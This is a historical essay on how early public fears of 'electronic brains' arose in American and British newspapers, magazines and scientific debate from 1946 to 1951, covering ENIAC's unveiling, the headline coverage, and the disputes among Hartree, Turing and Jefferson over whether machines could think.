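# How early public fears of "electronic brains" shaped computing research and policy

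## What early computers did, and how to tell whether fear of them mattered

"Electronic brain" was the popular name for the first electronic computers. American newspapers began using it in 1946, when the US Army showed its ENIAC machine to the public, and British papers were using it before the end of the year. "Giant brain" and "mechanical brain" meant the same thing, and the names lasted into the 1960s. For about twenty years, journalists, novelists, scientists and officials in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union argued over whether such machines could think, whether they would take people's jobs and whether they might escape human control. The argument is easy to document because so much of it appeared in print, but its effects are harder to establish. Fear of computers may have changed which research governments and companies paid for, or which uses of computers the law restricted,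 or it may have changed only how researchers and salesmen talked.

### What the machines did

From the seventeenth century until the 1940s, a computer was a person who calculated. By the Second World War the word usually meant a member of a team, often a woman, who worked through long tables of figures by a fixed method. The US Army needed about 200 such people to finish its firing tables, which gun crews used to aim. In the press release that announced ENIAC, the War Department (1946) used the word first for the machine and then for the people, within two sentences. ENIAC's first problem would have taken a trained human computer 100 years. The machine finished it in two weeks, of which only two hours were spent computing. The staff spent the rest reviewing the results and the details of operation.

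ENIAC owed its speed to vacuum tubes, which switch electric currents without moving parts. It had about 18,000 of them, weighed 30 tons and filled a room 30 feet by 50. A companion War Department release, *Physical Aspects, Operation of ENIAC Are Described* (1946), describes an internal clock that sent out 100,000 electrical pulses a second. One addition took twenty pulses, so ENIAC could do 5,000 additions a second. It could do 1,500 additions in the three-tenths of a second that Harvard's slightly older electromechanical calculator needed for one.

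Speed alone would have made ENIAC a very fast adding machine. What set it apart from an adding machine was conditional branching, the ability to take one of two courses depending on a result that the machine has just produced. Sir Charles Darwin, who ran Britain's National Physical Laboratory, explained this to BBC listeners in November 1946. His example, which Allan Jones (2016) recounts in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, was a machine that does one thing if a result is greater than 7 and something else if it isn't. A short program built around that test might run like this:

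1. Double the number in the store.
2. If the number now exceeds 7, go to step 4. Otherwise go on to step 3.
3. Go back to step 1.
4. Print the number and stop.

If the store holds 1 at the start, the machine produces 2, then 4, then 8, and prints 8. If it holds 3, the machine produces 6, then 12, and prints 12. The programmer never specifies how many doublings to do. With 1,000 in place of 7, the same four lines double 1 ten times to reach 1,024. The machine can make the comparison without any insight by subtracting 7 and letting a circuit respond to whether the result is positive.

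In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing thought instructions of this kind very important because they let a machine repeat the same few orders until some condition holds. He compared them to a notice that a mother pins up in the hall, telling her son to call at the cobbler's every morning for her shoes and to destroy the notice on the day he brings them home.

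The other novelty was the stored program. A stored-program computer holds its instructions in the same memory as its data, so its users can give it a new task without rewiring. ENIAC at first lacked this ability, and its operators had to set switches and plug in cables for each new problem. Before the machine was finished, its designers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly began planning a successor, EDVAC, with the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann (1945) wrote up the plan in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, where he found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ", holding both instructions and numbers.

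Turing gave the example of 6809430217, an instruction to add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and leave the result in 4302. The last two digits, 17, are the code for that operation. Because the instruction is itself a number in the memory, the machine can do arithmetic on it. Adding 1,000,000 changes it to 6810430217, which takes the number from the next position instead. By repeating that step in a loop, a programmer can add up a thousand numbers with a handful of instructions rather than a thousand separate orders. Mauchly told a Harvard symposium in 1947 that this ability shifted a burden from the operator to the machine. This ability was also the factual basis for later talk of machines that wrote their own orders.

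The designers' motives were mostly practical. ENIAC used about 11,000 of its tubes for an electronic memory of 200 decimal digits, whereas the whole of EDSAC, a stored-program computer at Cambridge, needed only about 3,000. Haigh, Priestley and Rope (2014), in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*, found no use of the phrase "stored program" before 1949, when a small team at IBM adopted it. By their account, engineers converted ENIAC to run programs in the new style early in 1948, an experimental machine at Manchester ran its first program that summer, and EDSAC entered regular service about a year later. Newspapers were therefore writing about an "electronic brain" roughly two years before anyone had a working stored-program computer.

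### Why people compared them with minds

The designers of early computers compared them to brains before the newspapers did. Von Neumann called the parts of his machine "organs" and its store a "memory", and he matched its input and output to the sensory and motor nerves. He drew on work by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had described nerve cells in terms of logic, and he pointed out that a nerve cell, like a relay or a tube, is either on or off. The War Department's writers also used "memory" freely in 1946, and they called ENIAC a "mathematical robot" in the same release in which they denied that it could think creatively.

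Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949) made the fullest popular case that a machine can think. Berkeley, a consultant who had spent ten months in Harvard's computing laboratory, argued that nobody could watch a living brain at work in any detail, so people had to define thinking by behavior. By his definition, a walker who stops at a fork, reads the signpost and chooses a road is thinking. A machine built by Bell Laboratories could likewise examine a number, find whether it was bigger or smaller than 3, and choose a process accordingly. His other argument concerned memory, because he took the basic operation of all thought to be storing information and then referring to it.

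But he cautioned that no machine yet built could think intuitively, make a bright guess, determine all of its own instructions or interpret a complex situation outside itself, though a fox could do all four. He expected machines to do most of these things eventually.

Douglas Hartree, a British mathematician who knew the new machines well, told BBC listeners in December 1946 that branching gave a machine "a limited amount of judgement". But he rejected the term "electronic brain" because the programmer had to work out every possible course in advance. This is a form of the obedient-machine argument, the claim that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do. The argument is taken from Ada Lovelace's remarks of the 1840s on an unbuilt mechanical computer. Berkeley and Hartree agreed on how the machines worked, but Berkeley judged thinking by what a thing does and Hartree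 by who had done the planning.

Other scientists argued against the comparison with brains by explaining how simple the machine's basic operations were. Jones points out that this argument was weak because nobody knew how brains worked, so nobody could say whether a similar account of a brain would sound any more impressive.

### Three fears, and awe

People feared these machines for different reasons, and one was the loss of jobs. Berkeley, an enthusiast, wrote that the machines did "the work of hundreds of human beings for the wages of a dozen", which a reader who did that work could take as a threat. Economists call the loss of jobs to machines technological unemployment. This fear doesn't depend on whether machines think, because a payroll clerk can lose her job to a machine that nobody believes is intelligent.

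Another fear was of losing control. In his BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" The obedient-machine argument offers some comfort if it holds, but Turing thought it held only for the way people then used computers. He said a programmer may give an order without knowing what will follow from it, much as a gardener plants a seed without understanding germination. He thought that imitating a brain would take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, and a program that nobody knew how to write. Still, he thought the danger was close enough to cause anxiety, and that it would arrive within the next thousand years, if it came at all.

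The remaining fear was that machines would lower the standing of the human mind. Turing separated this from the fear of lost control in the same talk, saying that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. A year earlier, he had included it in his list of objections to machine thought as "Heads in the Sand", the view that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope that machines cannot think. He suspected that intellectuals felt this fear most because they valued thinking most, and he suggested that they needed consolation more than refutation.

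In *Computers and the Nature of Man* (1986), the historian of mathematics Judith Grabiner argues that disputes about artificial intelligence since Turing's time have really been disputes about human nature, driven by alarm at the thought that if a machine can think, a thinking being is just a machine. Her cases support this for the philosophers and computer scientists she discusses, but they are weaker evidence about newspaper readers, who may have been worried about their wages.

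Awe is astonishment at the size, speed or power of a machine, and it needn't include any expectation of harm. Turing described an ordinary man who hears amazing accounts of what computers do and decides either that the machine must be a sort of brain or that the accounts are false. Nothing in the description suggests that the man is frightened. Darwin told his BBC audience that the planned British computer would correspond to "a rather higher level of the brain" than the American ones, and Jones finds no anxiety in the talk.

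People could also feel wonder and fear at the same time. When the journalist Edward Murrow introduced the US Navy's Whirlwind computer on American television in December 1951, he spoke of "mechanical and electronic marvels" and, seconds later, of his own "considerable trepidation". The word "brain" in a headline is therefore poor evidence of fear. It is better evidence if a writer names a harm and someone who might suffer it.

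### How fear could change a decision

Fear of computers could have had consequences through funding, regulation or rhetoric. Funding changes when a government agency or a company starts, cuts or stops paying for a line of research. Regulation means laws and official rules about what people may do with computers. Rhetoric covers the names that companies give their products, the claims in their advertisements and the reassurances that scientists offer to the public. Rhetoric is the easiest of the three to change, because a company can remove the word "brain" from its brochures and keep building the same machine.

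The direction of an effect is also not obvious in advance. Worry about lost jobs might lead a government to fund studies of computers, and awe might increase spending that fear would reduce. Fear of a rival country's computers is different from fear of computers themselves, and could have the opposite effect on spending.

Five questions help distinguish a fear that influenced a decision from one that was merely present at the time. The War Department's insistence in 1946 that ENIAC did not replace human thought is a good test case because it looks very much like an attempt to calm people.

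- Did the people who made the decision know of the fear? The department's writers used the word "robot", so they knew the popular image. That falls short of showing that they thought anyone was afraid.
- Does a record from the time, or a witness, give the fear as a reason? The releases contain no reason for the reassurance. A memo between press officers would count for a good deal. A memoir from decades later would count for less, because its author would know how the story had turned out.
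- Does the timing fit? Both releases carry the date January 30, 1946, more than two weeks before newspapers could print them. Reaction to the published announcement cannot have prompted the wording, though older stories about robots could have.
- Is there a rival explanation? The statement was true. A scientist had to turn each problem into equations, break those into single operations and have the switches set before ENIAC could do anything. It was also a sensible thing to tell engineers and mathematicians, whose laboratories were likely customers.
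- Is there a comparable case without the fear? If army press officers wrote similar sentences about equipment that nobody called a brain, habit would explain this one. If they wrote them only about computers, the case for fear would be stronger.

The answers treat claims of influence as either documented or only plausible. An effect is documented when a record or a credible witness connects the fear to the decision. It is only plausible when the decision-makers knew of the fear and the dates fit, but nobody at the time drew the connection. Even when the connection is documented, the fear may have been one reason among several. It made little difference if a tight budget or a run of poor results would have led to the same decision.

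## The unveiling of ENIAC and the American headlines, 1944–1950

American newspapers had a giant calculator to write about before ENIAC. On August 7, 1944, IBM presented Harvard University with the Mark I, a relay-driven machine 51 feet long and 8 feet high. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on August 7th*, it was out of date almost as soon as IBM had finished it. But IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, had insisted on a stainless steel case with blinking lights to make it look futuristic, as the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin recounts in *ENIAC* (1995), her study of the later machine's press launch.

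### The demonstration

The Army showed ENIAC to reporters at the Moore School of Electrical Engineering in Philadelphia, where Eckert and Mauchly had built it. Arthur Burks, a mathematician on the team, told the reporters that he was going to add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button. Burks said in a 1974 lecture that ENIAC finished in one second, before the reporters had looked up. He then had it compute the path of a shell that would take 30 seconds to reach its target. ENIAC took 20 seconds, compared with three days for human computers and half an hour for a differential analyzer, a machine that solves equations by measuring the motion of its parts instead of counting.

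Newsreel cameras could not pick up ENIAC's own lights, according to the technology magazine New Atlas, so the staff added neon bulbs and covered them with halved ping-pong balls painted with numerals. Newspapers printed pictures of a huge room full of wires and switches, in which the people looked small, rather than a group photograph of the eight men in charge. Martin thinks the people in these pictures seem to serve the machine, as in Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927).

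Later accounts disagree about the date of the unveiling. Martin puts the press conference on Saturday, February 14, but that date was a Thursday. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on February 14th* also dates the unveiling to the 14th, while HistoryNet's *The first large-scale electronic digital computer* puts a press conference on February 1. Documents from 1946 settle most of the disagreement. The War Department marked its announcement for release in the morning papers of Saturday, February 16, and on radio after 7 p.m. on Friday the 15th. The Pittsburgh Press story *Supercalculator gives answers in minutes to problems scientists work on for months* (1946) reported that Friday that the department would dedicate the machine "today". According to Time, about fifty scientists and mathematicians ate lobster bisque and filet mignon, heard half a dozen speeches and walked three blocks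 to what the magazine called the first public demonstration, where they too watched ENIAC calculate a shell's trajectory in less time than the shell would take to reach its target.

The public debut was on Friday, February 15. Reporters must have seen the machine earlier, because many of their stories appeared that day. A preview on February 1 would fit the January 30 date on the department's press sheets.

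The organizers had reasons to want a spectacle. Martin reports that Vannevar Bush at MIT, Howard Aiken at Harvard and George Stibitz at Bell Laboratories, who had all developed their own calculating machines, thought ENIAC was foolish. They believed the government should have spent the money on proven relay calculators and differential analyzers. In her view, a dramatic press conference was one way to answer these critics and win public support for spending on EDVAC, ENIAC's successor. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on February 16th*, the dedication was similarly meant to show the school's leadership and the Army's foresight in paying for the machine.

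Martin cites no letter or memo in which an organizer gives EDVAC as the reason, so the motive is plausible but undocumented. It is consistent with the department's announcement, in which the department mentioned interest from industrial firms and government agencies and promised that later machines would cost much less than ENIAC's $400,000. If Martin is right, the organizers wanted to inspire awe because it might help pay for the next computer.

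### The headlines

Martin studied 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She found them at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, among court documents from Sperry Rand v. Honeywell, a lawsuit over the ENIAC patent. The files included personal papers of Mauchly and of John Atanasoff, an earlier inventor whose work was part of the dispute. She worked mainly from the headlines, reasoning that they attract readers and that people who skim a newspaper may read nothing else.

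She sorted the words by part of speech. The nouns showed what writers compared ENIAC to: a brain, a robot, a human, a calculator or a computer. The adjectives showed which qualities they gave it, mostly speed, intelligence, infallibility and consciousness. The verbs showed what they imagined it doing. She then reprinted examples in five groups.

| Martin's group | Headlines reprinted | An example |
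|---|---|---|
| Brain | 8 | "Magic Brain Spurs Science and Technology" (New York World-Telegram) |
| Robot | 5 | "Robot to Yield Weather Data" (Philadelphia Inquirer) |
| Fast and intelligent | 7 | "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein" (Evening Bulletin, Philadelphia) |
| Human traits | 5 | "Mechanical Quiz Kid" (Pathfinder) |
| Calculator or computer | 11 | "Electronic Computer Flashes Answers, May Speed Engineering" (New York Times) |

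None of these 36 headlines mentions a harm or anyone who might suffer one. Thirty-two are about the machine's speed, size, cleverness or power. The other four are plainer, such as the Baltimore Sun's "Mechanical Mathematician 'Brain Child' of Hopkins Man", a local news story about Mauchly.

Three headlines come closest to presenting ENIAC as a threat. The Philadelphia Record reported that the machine "Does Work of 20,000 Persons", which might have worried office clerks, though the same headline called it "a Blinkin' Whiz". The other two are jokes. The Record told children four days later to tear up their books because ENIAC was going to end math, and the New York Post ran "It Won't Mind the Baby – Yet".

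The most alarming phrase in the collection, "a mathematical Frankenstein", comes from the text of an article in the Los Alamos Times, but the writer spent the rest of the sentence praising ENIAC for doing in one step, without mistakes, what would take a human brain countless days of headaches. ENIAC's first job had been a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, so some of the newspaper's readers may have used the machine.

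Only ten of the 36 headlines contain the word "brain", and the Baltimore Sun uses it as a pun. The word does not appear in either War Department release. However, some of the inflated language that Martin attributes to the press did come from the Army. The department supplied the phrases "mathematical robot" and "a giant of electronic precision", and journalists reused them. The Pittsburgh Press used the whole second phrase as a subheading, and the trade magazine Electrical Manufacturing combined parts of both in one headline.

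Her study is limited as evidence about fear. She doesn't report how many of the 48 articles fell into each group, so readers can't tell whether the reprinted examples are typical. Six of the 30 newspaper headlines come from Philadelphia, where local pride probably influenced coverage. The sample also survived because interested parties kept it. An inventor who clips articles about his own machine has more reason to save the flattering ones, and a frightened editorial from a small town might never have reached the file.

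Two wire stories from outside that collection offer a small check on it, and their tone is much the same. The Associated Press report reprinted in *ENIAC 75* (2021) calls the machine a "30-ton monster", but does so while explaining that the Army had combined electronics with the ancient abacus. The N.Z. Press Association story ran in New Zealand under the headline *Mathematical Marvel*.

### Corrections at the time

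The articles beneath the headlines often corrected them. The New York Journal-American ran the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", but its article included the War Department's caution that ENIAC did not replace creative human thinking, and added that minds like Einstein's were still needed. The Pittsburgh Press repeated the caution and listed some limitations that the Army admitted: ENIAC couldn't predict when the US budget would balance, couldn't work out anyone's income tax and wasn't practical for Junior's homework.

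The Baltimore Sun reported that Mauchly "took pains to make clear" that the calculator didn't replace original human thinking but freed scientific thought from drudgery. That wording matches the department's release almost exactly, so the reporter may have copied the release instead of recording what Mauchly said. Mauchly went on to predict everyday benefits, including better clothing, food processing, housing and weather forecasts.

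A letter Mauchly wrote in the autumn of 1946 is better evidence of what he thought. An algebra student at the Lancaster Mennonite School had written to him about doing a problem on a computer. Mauchly replied that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, not algebra, and that a person must first decide which arithmetic it should carry out. He concluded that bigger and faster machines made it "more necessary, not less" for the country to train students in mathematics. He was drawing a practical conclusion from the argument that machines only do what they are told, and his reply would have served equally well as an answer to "Tear Up the Books, Kids".

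A few journalists made the same point. In April 1946 the Washington News reported that electronic "super-brains" could not actually think, and in Britain that November Hartree objected to "electronic brain" in a letter to The Times. Martin concludes that such efforts failed, since the exaggerated images continued into the early 1960s. She shows that the vocabulary survived, but does not show how readers interpreted articles whose text contradicted the headline. The American corrections addressed exaggerated accounts of what ENIAC could do, not claims that it was dangerous.

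### Whether the headlines shaped opinion

Martin argues that the headlines of 1946 changed how Americans saw computers for decades, and that after the press conference the public never again thought of them as mere desk calculators. She reasons that most adults learn about science from the press, and that the press has the most influence when readers have no experience of their own. Almost nobody in 1946 had seen a computer. She also points to surveys from 1963 onward, in which many people agreed with statements that resemble the 1946 headlines.

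The resemblance is real, but seventeen years passed in between. During that time Americans had television, films, novels and computer advertising, any of which could have taught them the same ideas. Martin herself cites Joseph Klapper's finding that the press contributes to people's attitudes but is not their primary cause. She argues that public excitement helped computers to spread, but that the image of an awesome thinking machine may have slowed their acceptance at work. The number of electronic computers grew from 2 to more than 200 in the decade after the launch. The historian William Aspray, whom she cites, attributed that growth to scientific and commercial factors, and she offers no test that would separate their influence from that of public opinion.

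In *From digital to analog and back* (1996), the historian Aristotle Tympas studied the electrical analyzers that power companies used from the 1870s to the 1960s. One kind, the network analyzer, was a scaled-down electrical copy of a power grid on which engineers could take measurements instead of calculating. In a later message to other historians of computing, Tympas explained that people had for decades called such devices brains or intelligent machines, and had even called slide rules "brainy". He thinks few people objected when the press presented the computer as a thinking machine because they were used to such descriptions.

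In the example from his message, an Atlanta newspaper reported in 1948 that Georgia Tech's "electromechanical brain", a network analyzer, had "thought out" problems for power systems from Florida to Pennsylvania, and that a power company in India wanted its help. This shows that reporters applied the word "brain" even to machines that worked nothing like ENIAC. But the report appeared two years after the ENIAC headlines, and the reporter could have borrowed the word from them.

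Earlier reports support Tympas better. In October 1927, The Harvard Crimson's *Automatic Thinking Machine Promises to Alleviate Labors of Mathematician* described an MIT device as a "widely-announced" machine that thinks for itself. Its inventor, Vannevar Bush, called it a "mechanical mind" in the interview and compared it to a machine that takes in lumber and chemicals and turns out boxes of matches. The story reached New Zealand, where a newspaper ran it as *An Electric Thinker*. Science News covered another prewar MIT machine in *Robot Mathematician Solves Nine Simultaneous Equations*.

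Tympas is right about the vocabulary, then. But his inference about the public has the same weakness as Martin's claim, since a newspaper's choice of words in 1927 is no better a guide to its readers' beliefs than a headline from 1946. A poll from before ENIAC could have shown which of them was right, but neither cites one. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the launch may have spread an old way of talking to many more people. Both accounts describe a friendly reception in 1946.

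### Unease in the magazines of 1950

In 1946, Time assured its readers that ENIAC "does nothing mysterious", but its cover of January 23, 1950, by the artist Boris Artzybasheff, depicted Harvard's new Mark III computer as a naval officer. The Computer History Museum's *Time Magazine cover with Harvard Mark III* describes the figure as having one eye, a cap and two arms, with paper tape in one hand and the other on a teletype. History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III* gives the caption as "Can Man Build a Superman?" The cover later drew a reply in the Soviet press.

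The article inside, Time's *The Thinking Machine*, called machines with superhuman brains "still a little frightening" and said their designers tried to deny that they were creating their own intellectual competitors. It also named harms, which the 1946 headlines had not. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, warned that automatic factories would devalue the human brain as earlier machines had devalued the human arm. The article raised the possibility that people would end up serving the machines, their brains shrinking as the machines' brains grew, until the machines ruled "perhaps without seeming to rule".

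Time reported that nearly all the computer builders worried about the effect on society, though most were less pessimistic than Wiener. Aiken, who ran the Harvard laboratory, expected computers to take over intellectual drudgery much as power tools had taken over spading and reaping. His young engineers joked that they blamed a machine when it behaved badly but called it a tool built by clever humans when it behaved well.

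A month later, John Kobler's *You're Not Very Smart After All* (1950) covered the same subject for the mass readership of The Saturday Evening Post. Kobler told readers that the new "robots" had more power for good or evil than nuclear fission. He reported Wiener's fears that the machines would leave ordinary people with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for, and that a dictator could use them. Aiken, who was infuriated by talk of mechanical brains, told him that the machines "can't think any more than a stone". Kobler ended with the builders' prediction that computers would create hundreds of thousands of jobs.

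Both articles are evidence of fear in the strict sense, because their writers named a danger and the people it threatened. But the fears came mostly from a few scientists, especially Wiener, and neither writer presented them as the public's.

Reporting from Washington that summer was more like the coverage of 1946. On June 20, 1950, the National Bureau of Standards dedicated SEAC, a stored-program computer it had built for the Air Force at a reported cost of about $250,000. *Washington's First AI Panic Happened in 1950*, an article on the local history site Ghosts of DC, quotes the New York Times report, which called SEAC an "electronic cerebrum" that could "remember and decide". An Air Force general said it would do in days the budget planning that had taken years, and the bureau's director spoke of "a new dimension of freedom to mankind". Despite its title, the article quotes no one who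 was in a panic about SEAC.

### Computer projects in 1950

In 1950, two of America's best-known magazines aired fears about electronic brains within a month of each other, but the country's computer projects do not appear to have slowed. The Navy took delivery of the $500,000 Mark III in March, two months after it appeared on Time's cover. Harvard was already building a Mark IV for the Air Force, and Harvard's three finished machines ran day and night, seven days a week. IBM charged $300 an hour for its big calculator in Manhattan and had bookings for the next six months. Eckert and Mauchly, now in business for themselves, were building six computers for customers that included the Census Bureau, the Prudential insurance company and a market-research firm in Chicago. Aiken had sheaves of letters from corporations that wanted to know what computers could do for them.

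Two apparent setbacks have other explanations. EDVAC, which the 1946 launch may have been meant to help, lost its chief designers, Eckert and Mauchly, six weeks after the dedication. They had refused to give up their patent rights in it, and the Computer History Museum reports that the Moore School felt it had to part with them. In 1950 Aiken announced that Harvard would build no more computers after the Mark IV. He told The Saturday Evening Post that it was time for American industry to take over and produce them in quantity.

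There is no sign that fear delayed any of these projects, probably because most of the customers were military. Time reported that nearly all the existing computers did only military work, and the armed forces were not going to give up faster calculation because of a magazine cover. Nervous readers had no easy way to influence them. Private companies were freer to hesitate, but these articles would not have recorded a company that considered a computer and decided against it.

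## The British dispute over the "electronic brain", 1946–1951

Britain's dispute over electronic brains began on October 31, 1946, when Admiral Lord Mountbatten, president of the British Institution of Radio Engineers, told its members in a dinner speech that it was now considered possible to build an "electronic brain". It would take in information about the machinery under its control and supply an "intelligent – I repeat, intelligent – link" to the action required. He said that some of the machines engineers were designing would exercise choice and judgment, and that one could even play "a rather mediocre game of chess". In a doctoral thesis on Turing, Gonçalves (2020) quotes the speech and credits Mountbatten with introducing the term, but American newspapers had used it eight months earlier.

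Mountbatten called the change a "revolution of the mind". According to *An "Electronic Brain"* (Press, 1946), a New Zealand newspaper report, he added that it gave scientists "formidable and serious" responsibilities, and he compared those who washed their hands of their inventions to Pontius Pilate. But he named no harm that the machines might do, and he looked forward to their freeing people from routine mental work.

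The next day The Times ran the headline "An Electronic Brain: Solving Abstruse Problems; Valves with a Memory". Martin traces the article to a piece on ENIAC that Hartree had published in Nature three weeks earlier, though the date and wording suggest that Mountbatten's speech influenced it at least as much. Hartree, who had recently used ENIAC in Philadelphia, complained in a letter that The Times printed on November 7 under the heading "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought".

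By then government scientists were using the same image. On November 6 the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research announced that the National Physical Laboratory had designed "a New Automatic Brain". This was Turing's design for the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE. In his BBC talk three days later, Darwin ranked it above the American machines as a brain. He then wrote to The Times that Mountbatten had been "fully informed" about ACE and had described its capacities "correctly in every respect". Mountbatten had left out its name only because the laboratory had asked him to. The year's boldest British description of a thinking machine therefore had the approval of the laboratory that planned to build one. The description also appealed to national pride, as in the Boston Daily Globe's headline "British to Build Robot 'Out-Thinking' U.S. Type".

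### Who mentioned Nazism

Hartree objected to the word "brain" because he thought it would lead ordinary readers to believe that the machine could think for itself. He supported computing itself. Gonçalves notes in *Can machines think?* that in February 1946 Hartree had played a key role in persuading the Royal Society to fund the Manchester computing laboratory, where Turing later worked.

On the day Hartree's letter appeared, The Daily Telegraph published interviews with him and Turing about ACE. Hartree said that the machine would always need a great deal of thought from its operator. Turing expected that, possibly in 30 years, questioning the machine would be no harder than questioning a person. The same report contained the harshest remark of the dispute, that the fashion for decrying human reason was a path that "leads straight to Nazism".

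Martin quotes a newspaper that credits this remark to Turing. Gonçalves, working from the Telegraph report, attributes it to Hartree, who almost certainly said it. In the report, the remark follows Hartree's denial that ACE could ever completely replace the human brain, and it is consistent with his letter to The Times. It would be an odd remark for Turing, who predicted conversations with machines in the same article and asked for "fair play for the machines" a few months later. Both men appeared in the story, so another newspaper could easily have switched their names when shortening it.

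Hartree feared what people might come to believe about themselves, and he said nothing about machines harming anyone. Britain had been at war with Germany eighteen months earlier, and he thought that contempt for human reason had political consequences.

### Whether "programmed" means "foreseen"

After writing to The Times, Hartree discovered that Ada Lovelace had made his point a century earlier. In *Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1949) he quoted her remarks on the Analytical Engine, the mechanical computer Charles Babbage had planned. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." Hartree thought this was true even of instructions that involved "judgment", because the designer and the operator had done all the thinking beforehand. IBM later used the same argument to sell computers.

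Turing had already replied to this in February 1947, in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society. He agreed that a machine that departed from its instructions had made a mistake, and that people had so far treated the machines as "slaves", giving them only jobs whose every stage the user understood in principle. But he asked whether people always had to use them that way.

The obedient-machine argument conflates the claim that a machine does only what its program orders with the claim that whoever wrote the program knows what the machine will do. Turing accepted the first claim but rejected the second.

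In 1951 visitors to the Festival of Britain could play a Ferranti computer at Nim. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) describes a version of the game in which two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a set of 13, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can always win by taking one counter, which leaves 12, and then taking four minus the number the opponent just took, which leaves 8, 4 and finally 0. A programmer who gives a machine this rule knows before the game starts that the machine will win if it goes first.

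Other programs are just as simple but much harder to predict. One halves the number in the machine's store if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and stops when the number reaches 1. Starting from 26, it stops after 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps, and the number climbs as high as 9,232. Somebody could write these rules in a minute and understand each one perfectly without suspecting that 26 and 27 would behave so differently, even though the program determines every step.

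Max Newman, the mathematician who had started the Manchester project, explained in his 1951 BBC talk why such cases are common. If a computer needed 100,000 instructions to perform 100,000 operations, somebody would have to punch them all on tape and might as well do the sums with a pencil. Computers are useful because a few instructions can produce a very long calculation. Newman said this also meant that even a program of moderate length could become so complex that its composer couldn't predict the course of the calculation. He concluded that Lovelace's dictum "needs to be received with some reserve".

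Lovelace wrote that the machine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform, but in his own BBC talk that month, Hartree quoted her as saying that it can *only* do what we know how to order. Turing noticed the difference. He granted that readers could easily infer the "only" from the rest of her passage, but he thought the stronger claim was false.

*What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace*, an article from the University of Birmingham, raises a better objection to Turing. Lovelace wrote about whether a machine could originate anything, and in 1950 Turing answered partly by pointing out that machines often surprised him. But something can be surprising without originating anything, as a pair of dice can surprise a gambler. Turing tried to connect the two ideas in his 1951 talk, saying that if a machine did something interesting that nobody had anticipated,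 he would be inclined to credit the machine, though Hartree could reasonably have credited the programmer.

But the question of credit matters little to people who fear losing control. The argument that machines only follow orders is reassuring only if the people giving the orders can predict the results, and often they can't. Unpredictability alone doesn't make a computer dangerous, since an unexpected number in a table of results is harmless. But frightened people need some other reason to feel safe, such as limits on what the machine controls.

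Hartree wrote in 1949 that whether equipment could learn, and so "think for itself", was "a stimulating and exciting question". He denied only that the machines built or planned at the time could do this. Turing had told the mathematicians in 1947 that he wanted "a machine that can learn from experience", and that letting the machine alter its own instructions would make this possible.

Gonçalves thinks Hartree's objection helped push Turing toward learning machines, because he finds no mention of machine learning in Turing's writing before their interviews in November 1946. Later that month, Turing discussed the idea in a letter to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, who had written to the laboratory. He told Ashby that ACE could try out variations of behavior and accept or reject them "in the manner you describe", and that he had been hoping to make it do so. Hartree's influence is plausible,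 but the dates alone don't establish it, because Turing may have got the idea from Ashby or already had it.

### Jefferson's conditions and Turing's answers

The dispute returned to the newspapers in June 1949, when Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave the Lister Oration, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", in London. He would not agree that "machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. It would also have to feel pleasure at its successes and grief when its valves fused, and be warmed by flattery and charmed by sex. Merely signaling such feelings would not count, because an engineer could easily make a machine do that.

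Jefferson's standard was harder to meet than Hartree's. A machine that learned might answer the objection that programmers had planned everything, but Jefferson required the right feelings behind a performance, so no performance alone could satisfy him.

Jefferson also warned that the idea of people thinking like machines "lends itself to certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness" and weakens religious beliefs on which good conduct depends. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) connects these remarks to the Cold War. Like Hartree, Jefferson was alarmed more by an idea about human beings than by anything in the Manchester laboratory.

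The Times reported the speech under the headline "No mind for mechanical man" and asked the Manchester laboratory for a reply. Turing told the paper that the machine's work so far was "only a foretaste of what is to come". He saw no reason why it should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He didn't think even sonnets could be ruled out, though he called the comparison a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

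Two weeks later the British Medical Journal printed the oration with an editorial doubting that Turing meant the joke about sonnets to be taken too seriously. But the editorial also warned that people who failed to recognize the greatness of the mind might "be enslaved by machines", and it cited *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler's satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its more complicated machines.

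Turing gave his full answer in his 1950 paper. He proposed an imitation game, now called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. To meet Jefferson's demand, he imagined an oral examination on a sonnet written by the machine. The examiner asks why the first line says "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. Turing argued that examiners use such questions to find out whether a student has understood something or learned it "parrot fashion". He also argued that anyone who still insisted on direct proof of feeling would have to doubt that other people think, since nobody can feel another person's thoughts.

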